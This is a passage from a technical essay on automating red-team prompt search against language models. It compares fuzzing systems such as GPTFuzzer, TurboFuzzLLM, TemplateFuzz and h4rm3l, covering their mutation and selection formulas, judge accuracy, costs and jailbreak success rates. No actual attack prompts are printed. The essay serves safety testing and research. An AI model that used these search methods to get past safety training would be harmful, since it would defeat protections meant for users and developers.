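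However, each of these probabilities rests on two prompts instead of four, and the format after the packing question has no data at all. Making all ten slots of a larger grammar depend on one another would bring back the 10 billion separate cases, so the tester has to guess which slots interact. The tester could instead store whole pieces of successful derivations, as NAUTILUS does for programs.

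### Finished text or instructions

The rules above produce finished text, but they could instead produce instructions, such as "shop, rain, playful, list", that a second model turns into a natural paragraph. This avoids stilted prompts and gives many wordings for each combination. The grammar's parts can also be operations that change a prompt, as in h4rm3l, a prompt-search system.

But then relearning can no longer work from the text. Eberlein and colleagues parse the selected files to count their rules, and no parser can reliably recover "playful" from a freely written paragraph. The fuzzer therefore has to save each derivation during generation. This is easy because the generator makes every choice itself. The simple generator in The Fuzzing Book already has an option to print each expansion as it happens. Saving derivations is also safer when the grammar produces the finished text, since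 some grammars can produce the same string in two ways and a parser may count the wrong rules.

A second model also adds a source of error. If it ignores the instruction to be playful and the prompt works anyway, relearning still counts the success toward the playful tone. Testers can reduce this error by generating several texts from each derivation and checking a sample against the instructions. They also need to keep the texts, along with the replies and verdicts, because running the same derivation again will usually produce a different prompt.

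### What the grammar is still for

With a program like `bc`, the grammar was mainly needed to produce inputs the parser would accept. A language model replies to any string, even a misspelled or meaningless one, so every prompt is valid input and the grammar only reflects the tester's opinion about which prompts are worth trying.

In EvoGFuzz, Eberlein and colleagues mutate the grammar rather than the files, partly because an edited file might break the rules of its format. That argument is weaker for prompts. An edited prompt can't be invalid in this sense, so a tester could just as well mutate successful prompts directly. The grammar's remaining advantage is that its probabilities are easy to read.

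Mistakes in a prompt grammar are also harder to notice. A parser reports an error if a JSON grammar produces something illegal, but a model still replies when a prompt grammar has a garbled or useless slot, so the tester sees only a low score.

There is no clear reason for EvoGFuzz's bonus for complex inputs to carry over to prompts either, since it rests on an assumption about parsers. In the umbrella grammar, every prompt takes exactly five expansions, so the structural score is 25 / (λ × length) and the shortest prompt scores highest. If the grammar allowed one request to follow another, the score would favour prompts that contain many requests.

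The nearest evidence for such a bonus is weak. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that models answered harmful requests less consistently when the requests were several sentences long. The correlation with stability was −0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The analysis was exploratory, and inconsistent refusal is not the same as a higher success rate.

EvoGFuzz could still rank files by structure on the five programs that never threw an exception. Without the bonus, all prompts tie at zero in a generation where none works. Relearning from an arbitrary few would make the probabilities drift, so it is better to keep the old probabilities until a prompt succeeds.

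### What one generation costs

Suppose a generation has 100 prompts, with five replies to each and one judge call per reply, for a total of 500 replies and 500 verdicts. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A reasonable guess is 200 tokens for each prompt, including the developer's instructions, and 500 for each reply. For each verdict, the judge reads both, plus 500 tokens of grading instructions, and writes 100 tokens. In total, the target model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 250,000, while the judge reads 600,000 and writes 50,000.

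Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10, and Haiku 5.5, which is meant for tasks such as classification, at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 and GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20. One generation would then cost:

| Target model | Judge | Replies | Verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
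| Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | $2.70 | $0.09 | $2.79 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | $2.70 | $1.70 | $4.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna | $13.50 | $0.18 | $13.68 |
| Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | $10.80 | $6.80 | $17.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | $13.50 | $8.50 | $22.00 |

Fifty generations would cost between about $140 and $1,100. Models that reason before answering write more tokens, so the bill could be higher. Both companies halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait. The loop suits batching because the 100 prompts don't depend on each other, though each generation then has to wait once for the replies and again for the verdicts.

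A cheap judge adds almost nothing to the cost, and OpenAI's moderation model, a classifier for harmful content, is free, so the reason to pay for a better judge is accuracy. Most of the money goes on the target's output. Cutting replies off at 250 tokens would save $1.25 per generation with Sonnet 5.5, but it could also miss failures that come later in a reply. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) notes that models often refuse at first and then comply in the same reply.

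Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Non-reasoning, High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, at 66.9 tokens per second after an initial wait of 0.78 seconds. At that speed, a reply takes about 8.3 seconds and a verdict about 2.3, so a generation would take 88 minutes if the calls ran one after another, or less than two minutes with 50 running at once.

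EvoGFuzz took between 4 and 60 seconds for 100 files, including scoring and relearning, on one four-core virtual machine. Running model calls in parallel can make up most of the difference in speed, but it doesn't lower the cost. EvoGFuzz ran 142 generations in ten minutes on its fastest parser, and running that many with Sonnet 5.5 as both target and judge would cost about $625.

### Success becomes a probability

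A parser needs only one run per file because the same file nearly always gives the same result, but a language model can reply differently each time it gets the same prompt. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *decoding settings* determine how the software picks one. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, and the *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the probable ones. At temperature 0, the software decodes greedily. *Top-k* sampling allows only the *k* most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling allows only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

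A prompt therefore has a success probability under particular settings, and five replies give only a rough estimate of it. A prompt that works 20% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of tests. Selection makes this worse. If all 100 prompts in a generation worked exactly 10% of the time, about eight of them would succeed at least twice in five tries. The loop would select those eight and learn from differences that were due to chance.

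Larsen measured how much replies vary in practice. He sent 876 harmful requests, without any attack wording, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once:

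| Model | Five replies at temperature 0 | Five replies at temperature 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen reduced the labels to safe and unsafe, the average over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe.

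The changes at temperature 0 are surprising, since greedy decoding should always give the same reply. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the requests, and Llama to 73.4%. The judge also caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0, because for nine requests it labelled five identical replies differently.

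Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt in most cases, and more at high temperatures. For Llama at temperature 1, a single reply matched the majority label of all five replies for 90.3% of requests, and three replies matched it for 94.8%. But the majority label is the wrong standard for a search, because a prompt that gets an unsafe reply 4 times in 20 has a majority label of "refusal" even though it is what a red-teamer is looking for. Larsen also found that, for the median of the 454 combinations of request and model that produced full compliance at least once, an attacker would need only two tries on average. These figures come from small models and plain requests, so they may not hold for larger models or for prompts that a search has optimised.

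The best number of replies per prompt depends on what the tester wants to know. To learn which rules help, 500 prompts with one reply each are better than 100 prompts with five, because each rule appears in more combinations for the same total number of replies. To find out whether a particular prompt works, the tester needs to run it several times.

### The jailbreak oracle problem

Repeated sampling estimates how often a prompt succeeds. Lin and colleagues ask instead whether the model could produce an unsafe reply to it at all, within some limit on how unlikely that reply may be. They call this the *jailbreak oracle problem*. "Oracle" here means a procedure that answers a yes-or-no question about a prompt, not a test of correct behaviour as in software testing. Given a model *M*, decoding settings *D*, a prompt *p* and a judge *J*, the question is whether there is a reply *r* such that

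Pr(*r* | *M*, *p*, *D*) ≥ τ(length of *r*)  and  *J*(*p*, *r*) = 1

The threshold τ has to shrink as replies get longer because any particular long reply is very improbable. If each token had a probability of 0.5, a given 20-token reply would appear about once in a million tries. Lin and colleagues set τ(*n*) = ε × *L*ₙ, where *L*ₙ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of a sampled reply and the tester chooses ε.

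They use ε = 10⁻⁴ and describe this as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That is too simple, because in the 20-token example a reply right at the threshold would appear about once in 10 billion tries. The threshold applies to one exact wording, whereas a prompt's success probability is the total probability of all unsafe wordings. A prompt could succeed 10% of the time through thousands of different replies that each fall below the threshold, and the answer to the oracle problem would still be no.

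Even so, a tester who learns a grammar under one sampling setting can't assume that it describes the model under another. Lin and colleagues built a search for unsafe replies and ran it on 128 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B with its default settings, the search found an unsafe reply for 24% of the requests, while ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found one for 12%. With top-k sampling, the search succeeded on more than 90%. Thirty requests looked safe under the default settings but produced unsafe replies under every other setting they tried. The search deliberately looks for unlikely replies, so these percentages don't show how often users would get unsafe ones.

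Greedy decoding also missed many unsafe replies to prompts from attack methods. On Llama 3.1, one set of attack prompts succeeded 25% of the time with greedy decoding, while the search found unsafe replies for 39%. On Qwen 3, the figures for another set were 13% and 47%.

If the search finds an unsafe reply, that reply is the evidence, but finding none can be very weak evidence that none exists. On Llama 3.1 8B with default settings, the search reached its ten-minute limit on 89 of the 128 requests. It found unsafe replies for 31, so it exhausted the possibilities for only 8.

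The reliability of a positive answer depends on the judge. In the umbrella example, anyone can check the reply for the word. When the judge can be wrong, examining more replies creates more chances for a false alarm. Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 2% in the sample from Wan and colleagues. A judge with that rate and independent errors would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 87% of the time.

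## Prompt-search systems that already learn from a judge

A short search of recent preprints found no system that relearns a probabilistic grammar of prompts from a harm judge's verdicts, though one may exist under another description. Several systems come close. Each generates prompts, has a judge decide which ones worked, and uses the verdicts to choose what to try next. They differ mainly in whether each round changes the text of a prompt, the choice of edits, a small program or the whole attack procedure.

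The developers report success rates scored by the systems' own judges, mostly for attacks on models that have since been replaced. These rates are useful for comparing search methods on the same model, but they are a poor guide to how well the attacks work on the models people use now.

### GPTFuzzer and its pool of templates

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, evolves whole templates. A template is a passage of text with a placeholder for a harmful request, so the same template can carry many requests. The pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and posted online. Each round has five steps:

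1. Select a template from the pool.
2. Have ChatGPT change it by writing another in the same style, merging it with a second template, lengthening it, shortening it or rephrasing it.
3. Put the harmful requests into the new template and send the results to the target model.
4. Have the judge classify every reply.
5. Add the new template to the pool if at least one reply was judge-positive, and otherwise discard it.

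In the main tests there were 100 requests, and a template's reward was the share of its 100 replies that the judge called unsafe.

For the first step, Yu and colleagues adapted a standard formula for dividing effort between options that have done well and options that have had few trials:

score = *r̄* + *c* × √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* is how often the fuzzer has selected it, *N* is the total number of rounds, and the constant *c* sets how much the score favors templates with few trials. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. A template with an average reward of 0.6 over 30 selections scores 0.87, and one with an average of 0.2 over two selections scores 1.08. The fuzzer selects the weaker template because it has been tried only twice. If that template's average stays at 0.2, the fuzzer selects it three times before returning to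 the stronger one.

This rule can still spend most of its effort on the descendants of one early success. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges the templates in a tree, with each new template below the one it came from. The search starts at the root and keeps moving to the branch with the highest score, using the same formula with *N* now counting visits to the parent. An ordinary tree search would continue to the end of a branch, but GPTFuzzer has a fixed chance of stopping at each step and using the template it has reached. It also reduces the reward for long lineages:

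reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The path runs from the root to the selected template, and every template on it receives the reduced reward. The formula applies only if the original reward is above zero. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the system, sets α to 0.1, β to 0.2 and the chance of stopping to 0.1. With these settings, a new template that works on 90% of requests produces a reward of 0.7 if its parent is one of the original templates (a path of length 2), and 0.3 if its parent is four generations below an original template.

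Because of the minimum β, one false positive from the judge can earn a lineage as much credit as 40 real successes. If the judge marks one of a template's 100 replies as a success, the template's reward is 0.01, which the formula raises to 0.2. A template with 40 replies marked as successes also ends up at 0.2 if its parent is an original template.

The 2024 version compared selection rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, using 100 requests on which all the human-written templates had failed. The percentages are shares of those requests:

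| Selection rule | Best single template | Best five templates together |
|---|---|---|
| Each template in turn | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| Score formula without a tree | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Tree search with both changes | 57.8% | 85.0% |

Most of the gain comes from using the judge's rewards at all. The modified tree search beats the plain formula by only four points on the best single template, and its results had a standard deviation of three points over five runs.

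In 2023, Yu and colleagues set the target models to deterministic output when they measured how well the original 77 templates worked. This makes the results easier to repeat, but they don't measure success rates under sampling.

### How good was GPTFuzzer's judge?

The judge is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model that can process text quickly. To train it, Yu and colleagues put 100 requests into each of the 77 human-written templates, sent the prompts to ChatGPT, and labelled the 7,700 responses by hand. They trained the judge on the responses to 80 requests and validated it on the 1,540 responses to the other 20. They tested four alternatives on the same responses:

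| Judge | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| Search for refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |

RoBERTa was the most accurate and took a tiny fraction of GPT-4's time, so it was a sensible choice in 2023. The three rates in its row imply that about 35% of the validation responses were unsafe and that its precision was about 95%. If only 1% of responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 26%.

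The judge's error rates may also change during a search. The validation requests were new to the judge, but the templates were the same 77 that had produced its training data, and all the responses came from ChatGPT. During a search, the judge classifies responses to templates that the fuzzer has generated, often from a different target model. The fuzzer also keeps whatever the judge labels a success, so the search can drift towards the kinds of response that the judge misclassifies. A validation set collected before the search can't measure this effect. Later audits have tested judges on a wider range of attacks.

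The rule for joining the pool offers little protection against the judge's errors. If those errors were independent, a template with 100 harmless replies would still join 94% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because a flat refusal is easy to classify. Yu and colleagues found that the judge usually erred on responses that people also found hard to classify, and in the 2024 version they warn that such errors could misguide the search.

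### TurboFuzzLLM, PAPILLON and AgenticRed

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, kept GPTFuzzer's basic loop but made it much cheaper to run. They doubled the number of edits from five to ten, and they replaced the random choice of edit with a learned one. Their system keeps a table with a row for each original template and a column for each edit. When an edit produces a new template with attack success rate *r*, the system updates the entry *Q* for that edit:

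new *Q* = (1 − α) × *Q* + α × (*r* + γ × highest entry in the row)

Goel and colleagues set α to 0.4 and γ to 0.1. If the old entry is 0.2, the highest entry in the row is 0.3 and the new template succeeds on half the requests, the entry rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.03) = 0.33. The system picks edits at random at first, but later it picks them in proportion to the entries about 80% of the time. Each row then works much like a grammar rule with weighted alternatives, except that the alternatives are edits to a prompt, not parts of one. The system selects templates using a similar table with one entry per template.

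Two other changes save queries. The system drops a template after a run of failures, at most 20 long, and it drops each request as soon as the judge reports a success on it. In tests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Goel and colleagues allowed 4,000 queries for 200 requests and removed different parts of the system in turn:

| Version | Requests with a judge-positive |
|---|---|
| Full system | 98% |
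| Without the new selection rules | 76% |
| Without the new edits | 54% |
| Without early dropping of templates | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% |

Learning which edits and templates to select matters here, but dropping bad templates early matters far more. Trying a template on all 200 requests uses 5% of the budget, so a system that always does this can test only about 20 templates. Dropping templates early also discards some useful ones, though the system can return to them later. A template that works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing on all of its first 20 requests.

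Dropping solved requests keeps the search from repeatedly triggering failures it has already found, as FDLoop did with exceptions. But when a judge decides success, a single verdict is enough to drop a request. A false positive removes the request for good, and the system counts a success without finding a prompt that works. At 20 queries per request, a judge with a 2% false-positive rate and independent errors would wrongly remove about a third of the requests that the target model always refuses.

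PAPILLON, which Gong, Li and colleagues published in 2024, changes GPTFuzzer in a different way. It starts with an empty pool, which makes the search less dependent on known attacks. A helper model writes short scenarios to suit each request, and a two-stage judge filters out false successes. The second stage helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, because a response that both wrongly accept still counts as a success.

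All these fuzzers have trouble when the target model refuses almost everything. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) points out that many of the changed prompts then receive the same failure signal, so the search cannot rank them. Testing each template on many requests gives finer scores, but only once some requests succeed.

*AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole red-teaming systems, meaning the code that decides which models to call, what to ask them and how to use the answers. Feedback inside such a system can be written advice as well as a score. In one design, a language model reads a ranked batch of attack prompts, looks for patterns that separate the better ones from the worse, and writes a single piece of advice for the next batch. This advice can describe a combination of features that a count of separate rules would miss, but it is harder to inspect because readers can't tell from it how strongly it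 will affect the next prompts. The judge's mistakes could also spread further, because the search could favour an entire system that is good at producing false positives.

### TemplateFuzz and the probabilities of its rules

TemplateFuzz, a tool for testing chat templates, comes closest to relearning (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *TEMPLATEFUZZ*). A chat template is the fixed formatting that software puts around a conversation before the model reads it, for example to mark who wrote each message. This is a different kind of template from those in GPTFuzzer. TemplateFuzz has five mutation rules, one for each kind of element in the formatting, and updates each rule's probability after every round.

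It starts by trying random combinations of rules and giving each rule the average attack success rate of the combinations that included it. During the search, it computes a score for each rule *i*:

attack score = 0.2 × (average attack success rate) + 0.8 × (accuracy score)

score = attack score + *c* × √(ln *t* / *n*ᵢ)

*p*ᵢ = (score of rule *i*) / (sum of all the scores)

Damaged formatting can make a model produce nonsense, so the accuracy score measures how well the target model still answers ordinary multiple-choice questions. The square root favours rules the fuzzer has rarely used. Here, *t* is the number of rounds and *n*ᵢ is the number of times the fuzzer has used rule *i*. The weight *c* falls from 2 to 1 over the search.

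With these settings, the judge's verdicts have little influence on the probabilities. Suppose that after 100 rounds, two rules have each been used 20 times and have an accuracy score of 0.5, but one has an average attack success rate of 80% and the other 20%. Even with *c* at its final value of 1, their scores are 1.04 and 0.92, so their probabilities are 53% and 47%. Weighting by success alone would give 80% and 20%. TemplateFuzz therefore learns slowly from its judge, which also limits the damage from a few wrong verdicts.

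On Llama-2-7B, the best chat template from the full system had an attack success rate of 95.6%, compared with 74.0% when the system made its selections at random. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities, because TemplateFuzz also uses verdicts to select which chat templates to change. Across 12 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, Shen and colleagues reported an average of 98.2% in April 2026, where a request counted as broken if any of the five best chat templates succeeded. The average for the single best template was 90.5%.

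The judge is a list of phrases, some typical of refusals and others typical of compliance. Shen and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of a model-based judge, read the responses on which the two disagreed, and added phrases until the judges agreed more than 90% of the time. The phrase list is very fast, but changes to a chat template can affect how a reply is worded, and the list may count the new wording as a change in behaviour.

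The published figures for this judge are also inconsistent. The researchers report a true-positive rate of 92.7%, a false-positive rate of 8.0% and an accuracy of 88.3% on 520 responses that two of them had labelled. Accuracy is a weighted average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless responses classified correctly, which is 92.0% here, so it must lie between 92.0% and 92.7%. At least one of the three figures is wrong. The figures for the model-based judge have the same problem.

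### h4rm3l and its language of transformations

TemplateFuzz assigns probabilities to edits, whereas h4rm3l comes closer to a grammar for the attack itself. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) defined a small formal language whose basic operations each transform a text. A program in this language runs several operations in sequence, each on the output of the one before. Every program can be applied to any harmful request, and a reader can see exactly which steps it contains.

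The search keeps a pool of programs, starting with 22 examples. In each round, it selects 15 programs from the pool and shows them to a language model, which writes 20 new ones. The search then tests each valid new program on five harmful requests and adds the programs with above-average success to the pool. The pool influences what the language model writes, much as probabilities influence what a grammar produces, but the system assigns no explicit probability to each operation.

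Doumbouya and colleagues compared three ways to select the examples. The simplest is to select at random. The one they preferred gives each example a weight drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1:

weight ~ Beta(λ*ts*, λ*t*(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the program's attack success rate on its five requests, *t* is the current round number and λ is a constant. The weight has mean *s* and variance *s*(1 − *s*) / (λ*t* + 1), so it varies widely at first and stays close to *s* later. For a program with a success rate of 0.6 and λ set to 1, the standard deviation is 0.35 in round 1, 0.15 in round 10 and 0.05 in round 100. The search therefore tries many examples early on and concentrates on those with high scores later.

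However, the spread depends on how long the search has run, not on the amount of evidence. A success rate of 0.6 from five requests has a standard error of about 0.22 in round 1 or round 100, but in late rounds the formula treats this rough estimate as nearly exact. Doumbouya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose five requests for speed, which reduced accuracy.

The third method scores an example by its offspring, the programs that the language model wrote after seeing it:

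weight ~ Beta(1 + sum of the offspring's success rates, 1 + sum of their failure rates)

This distribution does narrow as evidence builds up. If an example has 20 offspring whose success rates add up to 6, its distribution becomes Beta(7, 15), with a mean of 0.32. But all 15 examples shown in a round get credit for all 20 offspring, so the formula doesn't isolate the effect of any one example.

After the search, Doumbouya and colleagues re-scored the ten best programs from each method on 50 requests. Averaging the published results for GPT-4o gives these success rates:

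| Selection method | Average of ten best programs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the program's own success | 80% | 68–92% |
| Based on the offspring's success | 71% | 46–84% |
| Random | 70% | 44–94% |

Selecting by success gained about ten points over selecting at random, but the single best program came from the random method. Random selection still uses feedback, because only above-average programs join the pool. The Beta formula may add less than that rule does.

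The re-scoring was less informative for Anthropic's models. During the search, some programs succeeded on every request they were tested with on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, though each was tested on only a few. Anthropic then noticed the repeated harmful output and added safety filters to the researchers' account. The best re-scored results were 44% for Sonnet and 82% for Haiku, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from the filters and how much from the small samples used in the search. The best results on other models in 2024 ranged from 74% for Llama 3 8B to 94% for GPT-4o.

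### What h4rm3l counts as harmful

The judge in h4rm3l is GPT-4 with instructions to sort responses into refusals, harmful responses and everything else. It also sees the attack program, so that it can decode a response if the program asked for an unusual format. To check it, the researchers labelled 122 responses themselves, with one to seven people labelling each, and took the most common label as correct:

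| | Accuracy | Precision on harmful responses | Share of harmful responses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Human labellers | 93% | 91% | 87% |

Doumbouya and colleagues describe the judge as strongly aligned with human judgment, which is generous given that 28% of the responses it calls harmful are false positives. The comparison also overstates the human labellers' accuracy, because each person's label helped decide the correct answer, and a response with only one labeller could never count as a human error.

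The sample came from a set divided equally among the three classes, so harmful responses probably made up about a third of it. If so, the judge's false-positive rate was around 15%. If only 5% of responses were harmful, its precision would be close to 20%.

The human labels defined harm broadly. One model agreed to write malicious software but produced no code, and the researchers labelled the response harmful because it showed an intention to comply. That may be a reasonable way to study whether safety training holds, but in a test of whether a model gives dangerous help, the response would be a false positive even if the judge agreed perfectly with the human labels.

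### From h4rm3l to a relearned grammar

Doumbouya and colleagues counted the operations in their most successful programs, and the counts differed between target models. They used these counts only to analyse the results. Using them to set probabilities for the next round would turn h4rm3l into the kind of loop that EvoGFuzz uses.

With three operations called A, B and C, the grammar could be:

```
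<program> →  <step> | <step><program>
<step>    →  A | B | C
```

Suppose the search selects three programs based on the judge's verdicts: A then B; B alone; and A then B then C. Deriving them expands `<program>` six times, three times with each alternative, so each alternative gets a probability of 0.5. A appears twice, B three times and C once, so their probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

But the counts don't record the order of the operations. A always comes before B in the selected programs, yet the new grammar is equally likely to produce "A then B" and "B then A" (0.5 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 1/2, or about 4% each). Order can matter a great deal when each operation works on the output of the previous one. As with the prompt slots, a separate symbol for the step after each operation would preserve the order.

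Doumbouya and colleagues found groups of very similar programs with large differences in success rate, so a program's success may depend on the details of its operations as well as on which operations it uses. Successful programs also transferred poorly between many of the models, which suggests that a grammar learned on one model would need relearning on another.

Human choices about the grammar would still have a large effect. When Doumbouya and colleagues removed the specialised operations and left only two general-purpose ones, the average five-request score of the 20 best programs on GPT-4o was still below 70% after 80 rounds. With the specialised operations, it passed 80% by the tenth round.

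In their results, success rates generally rose with the number of operations in a program. Complexity itself may have helped, which would support giving complex prompts a bonus like the one EvoGFuzz gives complex inputs. But the search built new programs from successful examples, so longer programs may instead have done better because they started from better examples. Testing the same operations alone and in random combinations would help to separate these explanations.

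Relearning would need a similar test to show whether it helps. Kirschner and Soremekun compared FDLoop with a fuzzer that generated the same number of inputs from a grammar with equal probabilities and no feedback. A study of prompt search should make the same comparison, give both methods the same number of queries, and check the final successes without relying on the judge that guided the search.

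## What code coverage gives a fuzzer, and what could replace it

A prompt search that learns only from successes has nothing to learn from until a prompt works. Fuzzers have the same problem with programs that rarely crash, and many solve it with code coverage. An input that reaches new code counts as progress even if it doesn't cause a crash, so the fuzzer can keep it and use it to make new inputs.

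Suppose a program reads four characters, checks them one at a time, and crashes if they spell `BUG!`. With 96 possible characters in each position, a random guess succeeds about once in 85 million tries. But each correct character takes the program past another check and into new code. A fuzzer that keeps the input that has reached the most code, and changes one random character at a time, needs 4 × 96 = 384 tries on average to get each character right, or about 1,500 for all four. If the program compared all four characters in a single operation, a partly correct input would reach no new code, and coverage would not help.

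### How AFL records branches

The fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) works this way without a grammar. Michał Zalewski developed it from 2013 to 2017, according to the *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* of AFL++, a successor that other developers began in 2019.

AFL adds a few instructions to each block of the program under test, a block being a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without jumping elsewhere. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an older document about the original AFL, gives the instructions, which in outline are:

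```
here = this block's number
map[here XOR previous] += 1
previous = here shifted right by one bit
```

Each block gets a random number when the developer compiles the program. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so the second line turns a pair of blocks into a position in the map. Each of the map's 65,536 entries counts how often the program took a particular branch, meaning a jump from one block to another.

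The shift in the third line preserves the direction of the jump. If block A is number 12 and block B is number 10, a jump from A to B adds 1 to entry 12, and a jump from B to A adds 1 to entry 9. Without the shift, both jumps would add to entry 6.

AFL keeps any input that takes a branch no earlier input has taken. Suppose the first input runs blocks A, B, C, D and E in order. A second input that runs A, B, C, A, E adds the branches from C to A and from A to E, so AFL keeps it. A third input that runs A, B, C three times and then D and E adds no new branch, although its route is quite different.

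AFL keeps the third input anyway, because it also sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It keeps an input that moves any branch into a range new for that branch, and the third input ran the branch from A to B three times instead of once. A loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 stays in the same range, so AFL ignores the difference. This rule needs no weights, unlike Kirschner and Soremekun's fitness function, which can trade coverage against exceptions and run time.

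The same document reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a text file. The fuzzer started from a dummy text file and used different kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | Branches reached |
|---|---|
| None (the starting file alone) | 163 |
| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 |
| Which blocks ran | 1,130 |
| Which branches ran | 2,070 |
| Which branches ran and how often | 2,597 |

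With about as many runs as the guided versions, blind fuzzing produced only the first four bytes of a valid list of edits, while the full AFL method built a list with four complete sections. In a second test that started from a valid list, the full method reached 2,040 branches, compared with 1,409 for blind fuzzing. Only the full method found a crash, and it found just one, so this is weak evidence that more coverage leads to more failures.

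Coverage also takes very little computation to collect. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* recommends more than 500 runs per second. By the earlier estimate, 500 replies from Sonnet 5.5 with verdicts from Haiku 5.5 would cost $2.79.

### Errors in the record

Two branches can land on the same map entry. If one of them is already known, the other can go unnoticed when an input first reaches it, as AFL++'s *MapDensity.md* warns. When *n* branches fall at random on *m* entries, the expected share that land on an occupied entry is

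1 − (*m*/*n*) × (1 − e^(−*n*/*m*))

For a map with 65,536 entries, this gives a collision rate of 7% for a program with 10,000 branches and 30% for one with 50,000, which matches AFL's documentation. A larger map has fewer collisions but takes longer to read after every run. AFL++'s *README.lto.md* describes newer ways of compiling a program that avoid collisions altogether.

Each counter is a single byte, so it returns to zero on the 256th count, and a branch that runs exactly 256 times looks as if it never ran.

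A more familiar problem for red-teamers is that the same input can take different branches on different runs. The program may use random numbers, run several threads at once, or find a temporary file left over from an earlier run. AFL therefore repeats each input that seems to reach something new. The source code in core.gen.tr's *AFL Internals* shows the procedure:

1. Run the new input eight times.
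2. After each run, compute a checksum of the map and compare it with the first one.
3. If the checksums differ, flag the map entries that changed and extend the series to 40 runs.
4. Mark the input as variable, but keep it.

AFL++ has since reduced the number of runs. According to its *config.h*, version 4.33c makes 7 normally, 12 if the results vary and 3 in a fast mode.

AFL++ also shows the tester a stability score, the share of recorded branches that behave consistently. Most programs score 100%. According to the AFL++ FAQ, scores above 90% are fine and scores below 80% or 90% warrant countermeasures, though a fuzzer can still find bugs with scores not far above 20%. At low scores, the fuzzer has difficulty detecting whether a change to the input had a real effect.

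A prompt search could borrow the idea of repeating only the promising inputs. It could send 500 prompts once each, then repeat only those whose reply the judge marked as a success. If there were ten, repeating each eight times would add 80 replies, whereas getting five replies to every prompt would add 2,000. But a prompt that works 20% of the time would fail its first trial, and so not be repeated, four times out of five.

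### Why code coverage fails for a language model

A language model runs nearly the same code for every prompt, so code coverage barely changes after the first few prompts. The software multiplies the same large tables of numbers in much the same order whether the model refuses or complies. The differences are in the numbers it computes.

A good substitute for code coverage would take little compute compared with generating and judging a reply, and it would give the same value when the tester repeats a prompt. The most important condition, and the hardest to meet, is that prompts that raise it must be more likely to lead to failures.

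### Neuron coverage

A neuron in a neural network computes one number, called its activation, from other numbers in the network. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Researchers introduced it in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore, as a counterpart to code coverage. The analogy is loose because a neuron that stays below the threshold may still have affected the output, whereas code that never runs is untested.

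A search also has almost no room to increase the basic measure. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. An ordinary set of harmful requests already activated 99% to 100% of the neurons in every model.

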